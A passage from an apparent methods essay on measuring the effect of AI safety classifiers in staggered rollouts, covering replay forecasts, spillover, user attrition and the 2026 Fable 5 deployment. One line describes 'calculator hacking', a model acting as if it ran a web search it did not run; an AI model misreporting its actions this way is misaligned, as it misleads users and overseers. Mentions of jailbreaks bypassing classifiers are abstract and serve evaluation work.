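| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Help with violent wrongdoing fell by 44% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. If OpenAI had switched on a classifier that had no effect on the day it released GPT-5.1, a before-and-after comparison would have made the classifier appear to achieve almost all of the 50% reduction that the hypothetical company hopes for.

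Rates also changed while the same model stayed in place. In the median category, they varied more from week to week within a deployment than from one deployment to the next. In the categories that varied most (above the 75th percentile), new models made the bigger difference. Williams and colleagues warn that OpenAI was also updating system prompts and making other adjustments during these deployments, so the weekly variation does not come from users alone. The distinction hardly matters to a company planning a rollout, because its own product will have both kinds of variation. It needs a group without the classifier in the same weeks, even if the model stays the same.

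### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues collected these figures to test a forecasting method. They took real conversations with one model, deleted a reply and everything after it, and had the next model write a new reply in its place. The share of new replies that the fixed grader labelled as misbehaviour was the forecast for the next model's rate.

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The model had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the actual rates until the next day, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

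OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but some of that comes from how widely the rates varied between categories, from about 1 to over 300 per 100,000. A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had, did about as well overall. Replaying was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

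The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The old model's rate, 11.0, would have been a better guess. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the live product, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

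In a staggered rollout, replaying conversations is most useful for separating changes in the model from changes in the users. The company can run the same conversations through the old and new models, which holds the users fixed, or run this month's and last month's conversations through one model, which holds the model fixed. In the earlier example, it could replay conversations from the 14 clusters with the old model to estimate how many harmful completions the new one adds. But leaving out the affected comparisons is safer, because if that estimate were off by a factor of up to 1.5, it could be anywhere from 13 to 30 instead of 20, and the corrected effect of the classifier could be anywhere from 26 to 37.

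The company can also run old conversations through the classifier before launch to predict how many harmful and harmless requests it will block. If the replay predicts that the classifier will prevent 30 harmful completions in its first two weeks and it prevents only 22, people may be rephrasing their requests until one gets through. But with errors as large as OpenAI's, a gap of that size does not prove that users are adapting, though it is a reason to read some conversations.

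A replay cannot directly show how users adapt, because the conversation stops at the new reply. The user never saw the refusal, so there is no record of whether they would have rephrased the request, opened another account or cancelled their subscription. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. But what the user does next matters much more for a classifier that blocks people.

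The method also misses rare harms. In OpenAI's experiments, the limit was about one in 200,000 messages. The hypothetical company's rate of 60 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations is far above that limit, but the most serious harms probably fall below it. OpenAI also left out API and business traffic and conversations with attached files, so we can learn little from the study about how well replaying would work for clusters of business customers.

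### Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026

Sometimes the safeguard changes during a study. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers sent almost all biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at first. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic expected fewer harmless requests to go to the weaker model as testing continued, so at launch it was already planning to change the safeguard.

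Three days later, Anthropic removed the model for every customer, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that an export control order barred all foreign nationals from using it, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could not block only foreign nationals. Its other models stayed available, except for the closely related Mythos 5.

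The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, and brought the model back on 1 July. On 7 August, it loosened the biology classifier, the change mentioned earlier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Blocked biology requests now went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, the fallback at launch. Anthropic released the upgraded Fable 5.1 on 1 September, with roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

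None of this was randomised, but it shows the kind of disruption a staggered rollout would have faced. If one had begun on 9 June with two-week periods, the withdrawal would have left only about ten days of data in the first four weeks. It would not have biased a comparison, because everyone lost the model at once. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality and had removed only foreign users, the loss would have been uneven, because clusters in the United States would have kept producing data while the others stopped.

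Anthropic restored the model on its own products on 1 July and later on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Until 7 July, subscribers on most plans could use only up to half of their weekly limit on it. A study would have needed both cloud customers and subscribers in every wave to keep these differences out of the estimate.

The August change is harder to deal with because it altered the treatment. Suppose the hypothetical classifier causes 50 benign refusals per 100,000 conversations in periods 2 to 4, and from period 5 a similar retuning cuts this by 85%, to 7.5. Averaging the fifteen comparisons by fortnight of use gives the following results.

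| Fortnight of use | Benign refusals caused, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| First | 33.0 |
| Second | 28.8 |
| Third | 21.7 |
| Fourth | 7.5 |
| Fifth | 7.5 |

The drop came from the change of classifier version, although it looks as if users gradually learned to phrase their requests to avoid triggering the classifier. The averages by calendar period are 50, 50, 50, 7.5 and 7.5, which shows that the drop was sudden. The ten-week average of 19.7 describes neither version, so the company should report each one separately, with six comparisons for the old version and nine for the new.

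Some changes give users different treatments on the same day. Anthropic says its work to reduce false positives for later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, includes taking account of "a range of account trust signals". If trusted accounts get a more lenient classifier, a cluster of established business customers receives a milder treatment than a cluster of new accounts. Randomising the start dates still gives a fair average over clusters, but that average will change as the mix of customers changes.

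### Users who learn

When people find a way round the classifier, only clusters that have the classifier are affected. The analyst should not try to remove this uneven change from the estimate, because it is a real drop in the harm the classifier prevents.

The company needs to know whether each person is learning separately to get around the classifier or somebody has published a method that anyone can use, and the grid of fifteen estimates can help. If in period 6 the classifier prevents 30 harmful completions per 100,000 in the newest wave but only 18 in the oldest, people are probably learning from their own refusals. If it prevents 18 in both waves, a method has probably become public.

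Developers also respond to what attackers learn. The Amazon researchers' technique led to a new classifier within about three weeks of Fable 5's launch, less than a third of the ten weeks over which the hypothetical company plans to average. By a cluster's fifth fortnight, users may face a classifier that has been repaired several times, so the company measures the combined effect of their learning and its own retraining. Repairs can also cause more false positives. Anthropic told Fortune in June that users might see more of them as it refined its classifiers "to respond to new threats", and the July classifier did flag more harmless coding requests. A company should therefore expect the number of harmless requests refused to rise in some periods and fall in others.

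### Users who leave

Refusals also drive people away, and the people who leave are not a random sample. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, so this is weak evidence about how many people leave. But even a few departures could distort the results.

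Suppose biology researchers account for 1,000 of a cluster's 100,000 conversations and 25 of its 50 benign refusals. After one fortnight with the classifier, they all leave because of the refusals. The cluster now records 25 benign refusals in 99,000 conversations. The classifier is no more accurate than before, but the benign refusal rate has fallen by about half because the users who were refused most often have left.

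Users leaving also distorts the measure of harm. If a cluster loses a tenth of its 100,000 conversations, all of them harmless, the 30 remaining harmful completions come from 90,000 conversations, a rate of 33 per 100,000. The classifier then seems to prevent 27 harmful completions per 100,000 conversations instead of 30.

The remedy is to analyse every account that was in a cluster before the launch, including those that have since become inactive, which medical researchers call an *intention-to-treat* analysis. The company divides each cluster's harmful completions by a number that the classifier cannot change, such as the number of accounts assigned to the cluster. An inactive account then counts as producing no harmful completions. This is accurate for the company's product, but the account's owner may be getting the same help elsewhere.

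Counting absent users as zero is misleading for benign refusals, because a researcher who has given up on the product has no refusals but is worse off than one who still uses it. So the company should also count completed harmless conversations per assigned account, which in the example would fall by about 1% in the clusters with the classifier and stay level in the others. A fall that small may be hard to detect across all users, so the company should also look separately at groups the classifier is likely to block often, and choose those groups before the launch.

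Statistical adjustment for people who drop out does not solve this problem. Basten and colleagues simulated trials in which 15% of participants left in each period and were replaced, with older people more likely to leave. A model with a separate level for each period, cluster and participant gave the right effect on average. But the simulated departure rate was the same in every cluster, with or without the treatment, which fits people who lose interest in a product for ordinary reasons but not people who leave because the treatment blocked them.

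### Freezing the safeguard or letting it change

A company can keep its classifier, main model and system prompt fixed until the study ends. The estimate then describes one known version, and any change in the effect over time comes from users or from events outside the company. However, known faults stay unfixed for longer. If the hypothetical company has the improved classifier ready in period 5 and doesn't use it, its users get about 4,500 extra refusals of benign requests in periods 5 to 7. A 14-week freeze from the launch of Fable 5 would have kept almost all biology requests blocked until the middle of September. If attackers find a serious way round the classifier, a responsible company would fix it without waiting for the study to end.

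A partial freeze is much less disruptive. The company collects routine changes and releases them on the first day of the next period, to every cluster that should have them. An improvement waits at most two weeks, and routine changes never mix two versions within a period. The company releases urgent repairs immediately to all clusters with the classifier, and the analyst records the date.

The other approach is to define the treatment as a policy under which each cluster, from its start date, has whichever version of the classifier is current. Retuning is then part of the treatment, so it cannot invalidate the comparison. This suits a company that is deciding whether to have a classifier at all, because it would keep updating any classifier it had. But the result depends on when the updates arrive. In the retuning example, the policy caused an average of 33 benign refusals per 100,000 over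 periods 2 to 6, but a company planning the next quarter should expect 7.5.

To measure updates that arrive after period 7, the company needs a lasting holdout. Holding out four of the 42 clusters allows about 120 extra harmful completions per fortnight. If all conversations are graded, the standard error for one fortnight is about 10 per 100,000. One fortnight of data is therefore enough to confirm that the classifier still prevents about 30 per 100,000, but noticing a fall from 30 to 20 would take several fortnights.

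If leaving anyone unprotected is unacceptable, the four clusters can instead keep the stricter version each time the company loosens the classifier. Comparing the stricter and looser versions cannot show whether the classifier is worth having.

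## When one user's safeguard affects another user

Comparing clusters that have the classifier with clusters still waiting for it can account for many changes in the product, but the comparison fails if one cluster's classifier affects another cluster's harm rate. The gap between the two groups then no longer equals the total effect of giving everyone the classifier.

The direction of the error depends on whose harm rate the spillover changes.

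| Channel | What changes | Estimated reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked users move to accounts in waiting clusters | Harm rises in waiting clusters | Too large |
| Blocked users move to a rival product | Nothing the company can record | Right for the product, too large for the public |
| Users publish ways round the classifier | Harm rises in treated clusters as more people look for them | Too large while few clusters have the classifier |
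| Treated users have fewer working methods to pass on | Harm falls in waiting clusters | Too small |
| Harmful output reaches people in other clusters | Fewer victims in both groups | Too small, if the company counts victims |
| The company retrains a model on both groups' data | Either group, in either direction | Too small if waiting users get part of the benefit |

The first five rows are conjecture. The mechanisms are plausible, but the sizes in the examples below are invented. The last row has experimental evidence, but from recommendation and advertising systems rather than safeguards.

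### Blocked users who try again elsewhere

Suppose half the clusters have the classifier, which lowers their rate of harmful completions from 60 to 30 per 100,000 conversations. Some blocked users try again from other accounts, and half of the prevented completions reappear in the waiting clusters. Because the two groups are the same size, the waiting rate rises by 15, from 60 to 75. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 75 − 30 = 45, although the total effect is still 30.

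The error grows during the launch because the same people crowd into fewer and fewer waiting clusters.

| Period | Clusters with / without | Rate in waiting clusters | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 / 35 | 63 | 33 |
| 3 | 14 / 28 | 67.5 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 21 / 21 | 75 | 45 |
| 5 | 28 / 14 | 90 | 60 |
| 6 | 35 / 7 | 135 | 105 |

When the analyst averages the fifteen comparisons by fortnight of use, the effect seems to grow from 56 in the first fortnight to 105 in the fifth, with a ten-week average of 75. The figures in the last rows are probably too high, since waiting accounts get harder to find as the launch goes on. A company could easily mistake this pattern for a classifier that improves with use.

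The early comparisons are much safer, and a little algebra shows by how much. Let e be the number of completions the classifier prevents per 100,000 conversations, d the number of those that reappear in waiting clusters, and p the share of clusters with the classifier. Then

apparent effect = e + d × p ÷ (1 − p)

If each blocked completion leads to at most one completion elsewhere, d cannot exceed e. The total effect therefore lies between (1 − p) × the apparent effect and the apparent effect itself, as long as movement between accounts is the only spillover and the classifier works equally well at full coverage. That range is 27.5 to 33 in period 2 and 17.5 to 105 in period 6.

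Linking each person's accounts and giving new accounts the classifier from their first day should prevent much of this movement. Users who leave for a rival product do not affect the comparison, because the clusters still waiting for the classifier do not change.

### Methods and harm that spread between people

In period 2, a sixth of users have a reason to look for a way round the classifier. At full coverage, six times as many do, and they can all use a single published method. The classifier may therefore work well in the first waves and fail soon after the last one, which would make the early estimates too favourable. Users still waiting for the classifier may also hear of a method before their start date, which would make the classifier weaker in the later waves from the first day.

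Sharing can also make the estimate too small. Some people get dangerous help only because somebody gave them a prompt that works. If the classifier stops treated users from finding such prompts, fewer prompts reach the waiting clusters. Say the treated rate is always 30, and the waiting rate is 60 minus 12 times the share of clusters with the classifier. When half the clusters have it, the waiting rate is 54, so comparing the two groups gives an effect of 24. The total effect of moving from no clusters with the classifier to all of them is 30.

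Comparing treated and untreated clusters is most misleading when the outcome counts victims. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 users report receiving a scam message written with the product. The classifier halves the number of scams that treated users write, but scammers send them to people in every cluster. With half the clusters treated, reports fall from 20 to 15 in both groups. The comparison therefore shows no effect, even though treating every cluster would reduce reports by 10 per 100,000 users. Counting harmful completions per account avoids this problem because it measures harm among the users who produce it.

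### Models that learn from both groups

AI companies often retrain their models and classifiers on recent conversations. If the hypothetical company pools data from all 42 clusters and serves the retrained model to everyone, the treated and waiting clusters each get a model shaped partly by the other group's conversations. For instance, conversations from treated clusters contain more refusals, so a main model that learns from them may start to refuse more requests in the waiting clusters. This would make the classifier look less useful than it is.

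In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) found signs of this in a large recommendation system. The company had randomised countries, and in a quarter of the experiment its algorithm gave more prominence to recently published content. Users in some control countries also began to see more of that content, although nobody had changed the algorithm's rules there. The increase was larger in control countries whose users had previously consumed much the same content as users in treated countries. Among treated countries, such overlap made almost no difference. The evidence is a correlation across countries from a before-and-after analysis, which Brennan and colleagues do not consider fully rigorous, but it is consistent with the control algorithm having learned from the treated countries' data.

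They also work out how much three designs should help. Let L be how much a user's outcome depends on data from other users, and let g₀ and g₁ be the value of the data that people generate under the old and new versions. If half the users get each version, and each version's data are equally useful to both, the errors are

individual assignment: (g₀ − g₁) × L

whole clusters: (g₀ − g₁) × L × (share of the learning that crosses clusters)

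separate training data: (g₀ − g₁) × L ÷ 2

Clustering is therefore better than separating the data if less than half of the learning crosses between clusters. That can happen in a recommendation system, where data from people in Brazil mostly affect what the system recommends to Brazilians. It is unlikely for a refusal classifier trained on the whole product's traffic. With 42 equal clusters and pooled training, 41/42 of the training data come from outside any given cluster, so clustering removes almost none of the error.

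Separating the data means each version learns from less of it, which causes the error of one half in the formula. In a staggered launch, the version with less data also changes during the rollout. The treated clusters' version would learn from a sixth of the traffic in period 2, and the waiting clusters' version from a sixth in period 6.

A live test at an advertising firm suggests that separation can fail badly. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, let one bidding model serve all the traffic for two days, so that it learned only from its own results. They then compared it with versions trained on data from when it had shared the traffic with an older model.

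| Training data | Cost per click | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own full traffic (the reference) | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
| Both models' records | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| Its own half of the records | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Its own half, plus the other's records where its own bid would have been at least as high | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |

In the live test, splitting the records left the model almost as far from the reference as pooling them did, although splitting had reduced the distortion to about an eighth in the simulation. The live test covered one advertiser for three days, its intervals are wide, and the reference had learned from different days than the other versions. The test is weak evidence for the filter in the last row, but it is a good reason not to assume that separating the data solves the problem.

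Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, keeps all the data and changes their weights. An extra model predicts the chance that each record came from the treated group, and the treated version then trains with

weight = predicted chance ÷ share of all records that came from the treated group

Suppose half the records come from treated clusters, but a request with a certain evasive phrasing has an 80% chance of coming from one. Such requests get a weight of 1.6 when the company trains the treated version and 0.4 when it trains the untreated version. Si proves that the weighted data match what each group alone would have produced if the predicted probabilities are accurate. The company still has to train and serve two versions, and accurate predictions may be hard to get. If it can go 14 weeks without retraining, freezing every model that learns from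 conversations is simpler.

### When the sign can still be trusted

A company choosing between two versions of a classifier may need to know only which is better, not by how much. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) study when pooled training data reverse the ranking of two bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among several options and learn from the results. These algorithms must balance *exploring* options they know little about against *exploiting* the one that has done best so far.

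The experiment still ranks the two algorithms correctly if the worse one explores too much, because it keeps wasting choices whatever data it receives. The ranking reverses if the worse one explores too little. An algorithm that always picks the current favourite can get stuck on a poor option, and its losses then grow in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that does explore, it learns which option is best without having to explore, and its expected losses stay below a fixed limit. It therefore looks like the better algorithm during the experiment, but it can get stuck again once the company retires the other one.

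Something similar could plausibly happen with safeguards, though the theorem shouldn't be assumed to cover them. A strict classifier that blocks every doubtful request produces no data on which of those requests were harmless. A lenient one lets some through, at the risk that they are harmful, and people can then label the results. If the two versions share training data, those labels improve the strict one too, and its rate of benign refusals may rise once it is deployed alone.

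Li and colleagues propose a warning rule for launches in which a new version's share of traffic grows. Giving more traffic to the version that looks better should improve the average over all users, so if the average gets worse, the comparison may have the wrong sign. Their model assumes that the quality of each option never changes, but in a real product, a new jailbreak could set off the warning or hide a problem that should have set it off.

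### What a growing share reveals

A staggered launch can help to detect spillover because the share of users treated changes. Without spillover, and if the effect is constant, the gap between treated and waiting users should be the same at 10% coverage as at 50%. When LinkedIn improved the data that advertisers use to target its members, the gap shrank as coverage grew. At low coverage, the few members with better data attracted far more adverts than the rest. At higher coverage, more members were competing for advertising budgets that had hardly grown.

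A gap can also shrink by chance. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives two permutation tests for distinguishing chance from interference.

The more general test shuffles treatment histories among users. From the people whose treatment did not change between two steps of the launch, the analyst draws a random set half the size of the whole user base. The analyst calculates each person's exposure, such as the share of their friends who have the treatment, and measures how strongly changes in exposure predict changes in outcome. A program then shuffles the treatment histories of everyone outside the set, recalculates the exposures, and repeats this many times. If there is no spillover, other people's treatments don't affect outcomes in the set, so the real exposures should predict no better than the shuffled ones.

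This test needs only random assignment, and it allows any pattern of change over time. A badly chosen measure of exposure makes the test less likely to detect spillover, but it doesn't make false alarms more common. The test's weakness is that it relies on differences in exposure between people, which can be small. If everyone has 100 friends and half of all users are treated, the treated share of a person's friends typically differs from 50% by only about 5 percentage points. If everyone reads the same worldwide forum, they all have the same exposure and the test can't detect any spillover.

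The other test shuffles periods. This gives it a larger difference in exposure to use, because exposure rises by 25 percentage points for everyone when coverage goes from 25% to 50%. The analyst pairs each person who had the treatment at both steps with someone who had it at neither, and calculates the gap within each pair at each step. A program then repeatedly swaps the two steps at random within pairs. If the average gap changed between the steps, the actual change will be larger than nearly all the changes after swapping. This test doesn't require data on who knows whom. On a real network of 1,657 college friends with simulated outcomes, it detected spillover more often than the first test.

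It also assumes that a treatment in one period has no effect in the next, and that any period effect is the same for all units. Both assumptions are strong, and a refusal classifier probably violates the first. If the effect fades from 30 to 27 as users learn, the gap shrinks by 3 without any spillover, but with enough data the test will still detect spillover. The company could hold exposure time fixed by comparing only each wave's first two weeks of use. If half of the blocked completions move to waiting clusters, that gives 33, 37.5, 45, 60 and 105, as in the table above. But a jailbreak that weakened the classifier on a certain date would also change those five figures, so the comparison can't prove that spillover caused the differences between them.

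LinkedIn uses the period-swapping test as a screen. It normally launches a feature to 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of users before measuring the effect at 50%. After the 25% step, the test compares results from that step with those from the 10% step. LinkedIn has a separate platform that can measure effects on its advertising market despite spillover, but it runs one experiment at a time and teams wait weeks for a place. LinkedIn uses the test's p-values to decide which experiments go first. This is a sensible use, since a wrong result only affects an experiment's place in the queue. A clean result is weaker grounds for a company to declare its safeguard estimate free of spillover, because the test may have had too little data to detect it. Han and colleagues also point out that using the same data for the screen and the main analysis may affect the main analysis, and that they have no version of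 the test for repeated checks during a launch.

### Extrapolating from half the users to all of them

An analyst can estimate the total effect without knowing who influences whom. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, use the average outcome over all users instead of the difference between treated and waiting users. If F(x) is that average when a share x of users has the treatment, the total effect is F(1) − F(0). The rollout provides F at several low values of x, and the analyst fits a curve through these points and extends it to x = 1.

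The shape of the curve depends on how people's treatments combine. If each contact's treatment adds a separate amount to a user's outcome, F is a straight line. If some effects depend on two people both being treated, F is a quadratic, because the chance that both members of a pair are treated is x². If no effect depends on more than β people at once, F is a polynomial of degree β, and β + 1 readings determine it.

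In the example where treated users pass on fewer working methods, the waiting rate depends on a contact's treatment only while the user is still waiting. That involves two people, so F is a quadratic. The averages over all clusters are 60 at a share of 0, 50.25 at 0.25 and 42 at 0.5. The curve through them gives

F(1) = 3 × 60 − 8 × 50.25 + 6 × 42 = 30

so the total effect is a reduction of 30, which is correct. The comparison of treated and waiting clusters gives 27 at the lower share and 24 at the higher one.

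The large multipliers make the estimated effect imprecise. To get the effect, the analyst subtracts F(0), which leaves weights of 2, −8 and 6 on the three averages. If the errors in the averages are independent and equally large, the standard error of the effect is √(2² + 8² + 6²), or about ten times that of one average. With full grading and some temporary differences between clusters, one average over the 42 clusters has a standard error of about 2.2 per 100,000. The standard error of the effect is then about 23 per 100,000, which is too large for the analyst to distinguish a halving of harm from no effect.

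Choosing a different degree does not easily solve the problem. A straight line through the readings at 0 and 0.5 multiplies the error by only 2.8, but it gives an effect of 36 here. A cubic through four evenly spaced readings up to 0.5 multiplies the error by 62. Cortez and colleagues advise erring towards a low degree when the right one is unknown. They also note that the method generally excludes threshold effects, which occur only once enough of a person's contacts have the treatment. A jailbreak that one person publishes and thousands then use does not look like a low-degree effect either.

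The estimator also assumes that the network stays the same and that only current treatments matter, so an effect that fades over time is a problem. In simulations on artificial networks with no random noise in the outcomes, the estimator was right on average when its assumptions held. These simulations cannot show how it would perform in a product that changes every week.

### When the baseline moves as well

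The three readings come from different periods. If something unrelated to the classifier adds 2 harmful completions per 100,000 to the middle reading, the estimated effect moves by 16. Taking readings at higher shares reduces the random error in the estimate. With shares of 0, 1/2 and 5/6, the multiplier on that error is about 2.2. But the last reading then comes ten weeks after the first, which leaves more time for the product to change. In period 7 the company can observe F(1) directly and doesn't need a curve. The estimator, which was always a form of before-and-after comparison, then becomes an ordinary one.

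Cortez and colleagues suggest a correction for period effects. If many people stay at their baseline outcomes throughout, the analyst can measure the drift among them and subtract it. Those people must be untreated, and other people's treatment must not affect them. Suppose the company uses its waiting clusters in the last example. Their rate falls from 60 to 57 and then to 54, entirely because of spillover. The analyst mistakes this for drift and adds 3 and 6 back to the averages. The curve then gives

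F(1) = 3 × 60 − 8 × 53.25 + 6 × 48 = 42

The estimated effect is now 18, where the uncorrected estimate was exactly right.

The central difficulty for AI products is that drift and spillover can occur together. Comparing users within the same period accounts for drift but is valid only if there is no spillover, while comparing outcomes over time accounts for spillover but is valid only if there is no drift. Correcting either comparison requires the assumption behind the other. If both drift and spillover are possible, the total effect is not *identified*, which means that even unlimited data would not determine it without further assumptions.

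In period 4 of the launch, with 21 clusters in each group, the company sees 30 harmful completions per 100,000 with the classifier and 75 without it. At least three explanations could account for this difference.

| Explanation | Rate if nobody had the classifier | Completions that moved to waiting clusters | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new jailbreak added 15 everywhere, and nobody moved | 75 | 0 | 45 |
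| Nothing else changed, and half of the blocked completions moved | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| Interest in dangerous help fell, and all of the blocked completions moved | 52.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

The earlier formula's range of 22.5 to 45 holds only if all spillover comes from movement between accounts. The classifier might also reduce harm equally in both groups by leaving fewer working methods in circulation. The analyst cannot distinguish this reduction from a period effect, because adding any amount to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the fit unchanged. Adding more waves doesn't solve the problem, because each period has its own share of treated clusters and its own period effect.

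Extra assumptions can still narrow the answer. As with the main analysis, the company can test the extrapolation on old logs to see how far ordinary drift moves the result. If the answer is often off by 20, the company should not rely on the method. It can also look for direct evidence of movement, such as a burst of new accounts, or waiting accounts that repeat a request within hours of a refusal elsewhere. If it has several large groups of users with little contact between groups, it can treat 25% of clusters in some groups and 75% in others over the same weeks. Any period effect common to all the groups then cancels out when they are compared.

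### Other repairs and what they require

Larger clusters reduce spillover in proportion to the share of contact that stays within them. If a blocked user's other accounts are in the same cluster four times out of five, 3 completions move to the waiting group instead of 15, and the comparison gives 33 instead of 45. As with the eight regions, larger clusters also make the estimate less precise.

*Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (Shirani and Bayati, 2023) models how effects spread between users over time. It treats each user's outcome in the next period as a weighted sum of "messages" from all users, where each message depends on the sender's latest outcome, treatment and characteristics. The weights are unknown, but if they are random and there are very many users, the average outcome follows a fairly simple equation from one period to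 the next. The analyst estimates that equation from the launch data and uses it to calculate the average outcome if everybody were treated and if nobody were.

Unlike the polynomial method, this algorithm allows an effect to pass from person to person over several periods. It needs many units, so the company would have to model accounts rather than 42 clusters. To estimate the total effect, Shirani and Bayati also assume that the average strength of influence between users stays constant and that random noise is independent between users. A jailbreak that reaches everyone in one fortnight would violate the independence assumption, so this algorithm also needs a stable baseline. Shirani and Bayati test it in five simulated settings.

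Another option is a buffer, which leaves out the waiting units most likely to be affected by spillover. Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*, studies community health centres in the United States, which people from nearby counties could also use. To estimate the centres' total effect on deaths, Tagawa compares counties that got a centre with counties that never did and were more than 75 miles from any centre. Tagawa estimates that the centres reduced deaths. In some periods, spillover also seems to have reduced deaths in counties that never got a centre, so using all of those counties for comparison could be misleading.

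For an AI product, contact between users matters more than the distance between them. The company could exclude waiting clusters that share many organisations, payment cards or online communities with treated ones. This buffer works for effects that spread between colleagues and friends, but it can't stop a method that somebody posts publicly from reaching the waiting clusters that remain.

Tagawa's method is more general than a buffer. The researcher first writes down an *exposure map*, a rule that sorts units by how much other units' treatment could affect them, for example into none, some and a lot. The total effect then has two parts:

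total effect = effect of a unit's own treatment at its actual exposure + effect of that exposure on the unit if it had stayed untreated

In the example with fewer shared methods, at a share of one half, the first part is 30 − 54 = −24 and the second is 54 − 60 = −6, for a total of −30. The 54 comes from clusters that are waiting and exposed. The 60 has to come from clusters that are waiting and unexposed in the same fortnight, because only they show the drift without the spillover.

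The method therefore requires some never-treated units at every relevant level of exposure, a starting period in which nobody is treated or exposed, and similar trends in treated and untreated units at the same level. Random start dates do not guarantee similar trends, because a cluster's exposure also depends on how many contacts its users have, and well-connected users may react differently to a new jailbreak. The map must also be correct, and the researcher must fix it before seeing the outcomes. The company would need a lasting holdout to keep some clusters untreated throughout. If the holdout had only four clusters and there were three levels of exposure, at least one level would have at most one cluster for comparison.

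## Learning from regional launches that nobody randomised

In most staggered launches, law and logistics determine the order of the regions. A company may add an age check in one country because a new law requires it, or leave a region until last because its privacy rules take longer to satisfy. The regions still waiting resemble the waiting clusters in a randomised launch, but whatever decided the order may also affect the outcome. The analyst therefore has to argue that the regions are comparable, whereas randomising the order would have made them comparable on average.

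### ChatGPT's age prediction

On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists signals the model uses, such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active, and the user's stated age. If the model flags a user as possibly under 18, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and depictions of self-harm. It also applies these restrictions when OpenAI is unsure, and an adult can remove them by verifying their age with a selfie. The rollout in the European Union was to follow "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements".

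Age prediction in ChatGPT reached the EU at least three months after its January launch elsewhere. Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026), the notes of an April meeting between OpenAI and European child-safety organisations, records that the feature was not yet available in the EU "but will be soon". OpenAI does not appear to have announced a date for the EU launch. Its *ChatGPT release notes* list the January launch but not an EU one. They also omit the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens, so the missing entry is weak evidence that the feature had not reached the EU. By autumn, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* mentioned no exception for the EU and described identity checks for users in Italy, so the feature probably arrived there between late April and the autumn. It may have arrived together with ChatGPT for Teens, which depends on it and which OpenAI began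 releasing worldwide on 18 August.

The January announcement gives no figures for the model's accuracy or for its effect on teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises to "measure and publish what we are learning" and points to new tests of how models handle sensitive requests from under-18s. Those tests cannot show how much teenagers' exposure to harmful material fell after January.

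OpenAI could use the gap to estimate that. Teenagers who gave their real age already had extra safeguards, so the study should focus on people whom only the prediction model would identify. OpenAI would run one fixed version of the model on accounts in both regions, without acting on its predictions in the EU, and count how often flagged accounts receive graphic material. The rules that delayed the launch might also restrict this. The figures below are invented and give the number of conversations with graphic material per 100,000.

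| Accounts | Region | Before January launch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably under 18 | Outside the EU | 400 | 250 | −150 |
| Probably under 18 | EU | 400 | 380 | −20 |
| Almost certainly adult | Outside the EU | 500 | 460 | −40 |
| Almost certainly adult | EU | 500 | 490 | −10 |

Among probable teenagers, the rate fell by 130 more outside the EU than inside it. It also fell by 30 more among adults, whom the safeguard does not affect, so something else must have changed differently in the two regions. Subtracting the 30 leaves an estimated effect of 100, which is correct if whatever else changed affected adults and teenagers by the same amount. Economists call this method a *triple difference*.

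### Why one late region tells so little

The EU has hundreds of millions of people, but a launch there has only one start date. Treating the 27 member states as separate units does not help much, because a European law or news story can affect all of them at once.

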